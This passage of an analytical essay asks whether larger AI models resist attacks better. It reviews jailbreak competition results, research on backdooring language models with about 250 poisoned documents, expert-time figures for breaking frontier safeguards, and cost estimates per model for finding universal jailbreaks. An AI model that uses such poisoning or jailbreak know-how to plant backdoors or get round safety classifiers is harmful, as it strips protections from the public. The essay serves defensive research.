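The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt at each kind of violation, the attacks succeeded for 20% to 60% of the kinds, depending on the model. With ten attempts at each, this rose to nearly 100% for most models. An attacker therefore needed a few more attempts against the more robust models, but could still exploit most of them. A newcomer could expect lower percentages, because the organisers had picked attacks that were known to work. But the attacks also worked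 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

The closest thing to a test of size was a comparison of two OpenAI models. The organisers describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times as large as GPT-4o, but they did not find it anywhere near ten times as robust. This is only suggestive, because the models also differ in their training, but it is still useful because both are much larger than the models in the controlled studies.

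For the other models, the organisers measured capability by scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). With around 19 models, a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Two small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, had similar capabilities but differed substantially in robustness. Longer reasoning helped one Claude model slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

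Capability is an imperfect stand-in for size, since a newer model can be smaller and more capable than an older one. Still, if size alone made failures disappear, one would expect at least some of the largest models of 2025 to have stood out. The organisers found the Claude models the most robust, but they did not connect this to the models' size, and participants repeatedly attacked those models successfully too.

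### Poisoned training data

The attacks described so far search for inputs that a finished model handles badly. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead tampers with the training data so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger phrase appears and otherwise seems normal. People used to assume that the attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

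Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

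The developer uses about 470 times as much compute to train the larger of those two models, while the attacker still needs 250 documents. By this measure, the attacker gains a great deal as models grow.

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the poisoned documents being more diluted. The same ability might let a very large Go network learn to judge rings from self-play alone, so it seems to help both poisoners and defenders.

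The researchers also fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, almost regardless of the number of clean ones. Further training on clean text gradually weakened one kind of backdoor. Nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a model with a trillion parameters.

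Poisoning is a different threat from the one in the Go experiments because the attacker has to alter the training data. KataGo had its weakness even though nobody had tampered with its training. The poisoning results therefore don't show whether a large model trained on clean data would have failures like KataGo's, but they are evidence against the general idea that attacks have less effect on larger models.

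### What it takes to defeat frontier safeguards

AI companies' safeguards include training models to refuse harmful requests, filtering what users send and what the models produce, and monitoring for misuse. Expert testers try to defeat these safeguards before and after a model's release. They mostly look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) contains the best-known figures on how long experts need to break a model's safeguards. The institute's testers attacked two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests related to biological weapons. They broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. They also broke the second, but it took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to develop a new attack. By then the testers had found a universal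 jailbreak for every system they had tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model without safeguards.

The two systems are an example of progress, not an average. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests, calls expert time a rough measure and describes some of the variation. Testers took about 30 minutes to break some companies' latest models and about 5 hours to break others. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, since anyone with the parameters can alter the model directly and run it without filters.

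As attackers automate their work, expert hours may also become a worse measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The most direct comparison between companies is in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, the research nonprofit that Adam Gleave heads. In July 2026 its researchers ran the same attacks, several hundred thousand prompts in all, against four frontier systems. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology or cyberattacks. They estimated what it would cost an attacker with their tools to find a universal jailbreak.

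Researchers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Finding an attack that worked on Grok in every area cost $58, and finding one limited to cyberattacks cost $24. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one with the same method would cost more than $14,000. They assumed a low-effort attacker, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

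Two of the four systems therefore held, but only against the attacks that FAR.AI chose and up to a certain cost. In the Go experiments, finding the original cyclic attack took about 2,200 GPU-days, or some 52,000 GPU-hours, which comes to over $50,000 at an assumed price of a dollar an hour. If Wang and colleagues had stopped after $14,000, they might well have concluded that nobody could exploit KataGo once they had blocked the early-passing trick.

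Fable 5 had also already been jailbroken, which prompted the US government to impose export controls, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. By the start of July 2026, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt were independent, someone using the technique would need more than 100 attempts on average, enough for the company to notice. A different technique might succeed more often.

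SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes how Anthropic had earlier disputed another person's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its launch. Whether a system has been jailbroken depends partly on what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, says only that the company found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, which does not rule out less serious ones.

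Short testing periods are another reason for caution. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). If an attack takes a skilled person a few weeks to develop, a test lasting a few days will probably miss it.

### Size or safeguards

Attacking the best-protected frontier systems clearly takes more effort than it used to. Frontier models have probably grown over the same period, but their safeguards have also changed, so the trend alone doesn't show how much size contributed. Comparisons that hold a model's size fixed suggest that safeguards and training explain most of the increase.

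| Comparison | Difference in attack cost | Difference in size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, GCG (Ehghaghi and colleagues) | 20 times | 15 times |
| The same models, ready-made prompts | 2.8 times | 15 times |
| Tulu 3 before and after its first fine-tuning, ready-made prompts | 5.7 times | None |
| One frontier model, biological misuse against other harmful requests (Davies) | About 30 times | None |
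| Two frontier systems released six months apart (UK AI Security Institute) | About 40 times | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 against the two strongest systems (FAR.AI) | Over 200 times | Unknown |

The effort of each attack is measured in compute, expert time or dollars, so only the ratios can be compared, and only loosely. The fourth row is the most informative about the frontier. The testers needed about 5 hours to jailbreak one model for requests about biological misuse, but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request. The model's parameters were the same in both cases, but the company had put more work into the biological area, and that alone made an attack there take about 30 times longer. This difference is nearly as large as the one between the two systems released six months apart.

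Davies recalls that people once expected smarter models to understand the situation too well to be tricked into giving harmful answers. The testers have not yet seen evidence that this is the main source of improvement. The UK AI Security Institute instead credits the effort and money companies put into developing, testing and deploying their defences. It also notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if the model monitoring it is weaker and can't follow the conversation.

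Anthropic, for example, offers its most powerful model in two forms, Fable for general use and Mythos for approved organisations. The company's card for version 5.1 confirms that the two have identical parameters. Fable blocks many requests in biology and cybersecurity that Mythos allows. When Fable 5's classifiers detected a cybersecurity task, an older, less capable model took over, so Fable 5 performed such tasks about as well as that older model, according to Anthropic. Any protection this adds against cyber misuse comes from software around the model, which a company could also put around a smaller one. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the newest pair works the same way.

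The underlying model did not improve in every respect either, since Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was, however, the most robust Claude model so far on one external benchmark of resistance to planted instructions. Safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website improved its answers to harmful requests, again without changing its parameters.

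FAR.AI's results fit the same explanation. Its researchers found only weaknesses to known types of attack, against which other frontier developers already have working defences. They attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. A lack of scale seems unlikely to explain Grok's low score, if Grok 4.5 took roughly as much compute to train as Grok 4.

These results don't rule out a contribution from size. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples of attacks to reach a given level of robustness, so the same amount of safety training may achieve more in a larger model. Larger models may also make better filters. Size and safeguards could therefore strengthen each other, in which case robustness can't be split into a part due to size and a part due to safeguards. Testing this would require putting the same safeguards around models of several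 sizes and developing new attacks against each one, which none of these tests did.

### If attacks become too expensive to find

Someone who raises the size objection could accept all of this and still reasonably argue that a failure may not matter in practice if finding it takes more resources than anyone has. Ehghaghi and colleagues compare jailbreaks with older kinds of computer security, where engineers judge a system by the work it takes to break it. In principle anyone can break a cipher by trying every key, but a good cipher has too many keys for anyone to finish.

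If increases like the one that the UK AI Security Institute measured continued, with the expert work required rising 40-fold every six months, 7 hours would become 280 hours after six months and 11,200 hours after a year, or about six years of full-time work for one person. Two systems are far too few to support such a forecast, but the direction is encouraging for the defender, and some experts have become more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast episode from July 2026, introduces Gleave as someone who was until recently fairly pessimistic about defending against people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible.

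The main weakness of this case is that attackers also improve. Davies reports that over two years of testing, whenever defenders made progress, the testers responded with more sophisticated attacks. Only the first attacker has to pay to discover a universal jailbreak, since others can copy it as Pelrine copied the cyclic attack. A cost such as $14,000 might stop a hobbyist from finding one, but a government or a large criminal group could easily afford it, and anyone they shared the jailbreak with would pay almost nothing.

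An attacker who wants help with something harmful can also choose whichever capable model is cheapest to break. As long as one can be broken for $58, the $14,000 cost of breaking another protects that company's product more than it protects the public. Having a choice of models is less useful to an attacker who wants to manipulate a particular system, such as a bank's agent, because they have to break whichever model the bank uses.

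An attacker can download a KataGo network and play millions of games against it in private, and KataGo's developers can't repair copies that people already have. A company that hosts its own model, however, can watch for repeated attempts, ban accounts and add a new filter within weeks, as Anthropic did for Fable 5. These defenses make each attack harder to find and less valuable. But this advantage comes from controlling access to the model, whatever its size, so it disappears when a developer releases the parameters.
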